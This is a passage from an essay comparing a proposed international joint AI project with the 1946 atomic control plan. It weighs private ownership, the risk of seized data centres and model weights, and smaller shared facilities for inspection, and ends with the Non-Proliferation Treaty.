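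Other obstacles are new. In 1946 governments owned the American and Soviet atomic programmes, and most of the plants that the authority would have run did not yet exist. Today companies own much of the AI industry, and Sinha reports that investors expected Anthropic alone to go public at a valuation of more than two trillion dollars. A joint project would have to buy or take over parts of several such companies, or persuade them to stop competing with it.

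Spreading the project's facilities among countries would also give less protection than spreading atomic plants would. A government that seized a data centre with a finished model inside could start using the model almost at once, whereas one that seized an atomic plant would still need time to make material and build bombs. Scientists from every member country would take home what they had learned. The project might have to keep the weights where no single government could copy them, which nobody knows how to guarantee against a capable state.

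A smaller joint project would avoid some of these problems. Rivals could start with the trusted data centre that inspectors need to repeat samples of training, or with a laboratory for safety research. The United States and China would not have to surrender their most valuable models for either project, but they could still race each other elsewhere.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty later adopted roughly the arrangement that the 1946 report had rejected, in which countries run their own nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. Iraq showed that the report was right about how much inspectors could miss. Yet far fewer countries have the bomb than could build it, so inspection, together with the other restraints on governments, has worked better than the report predicted.
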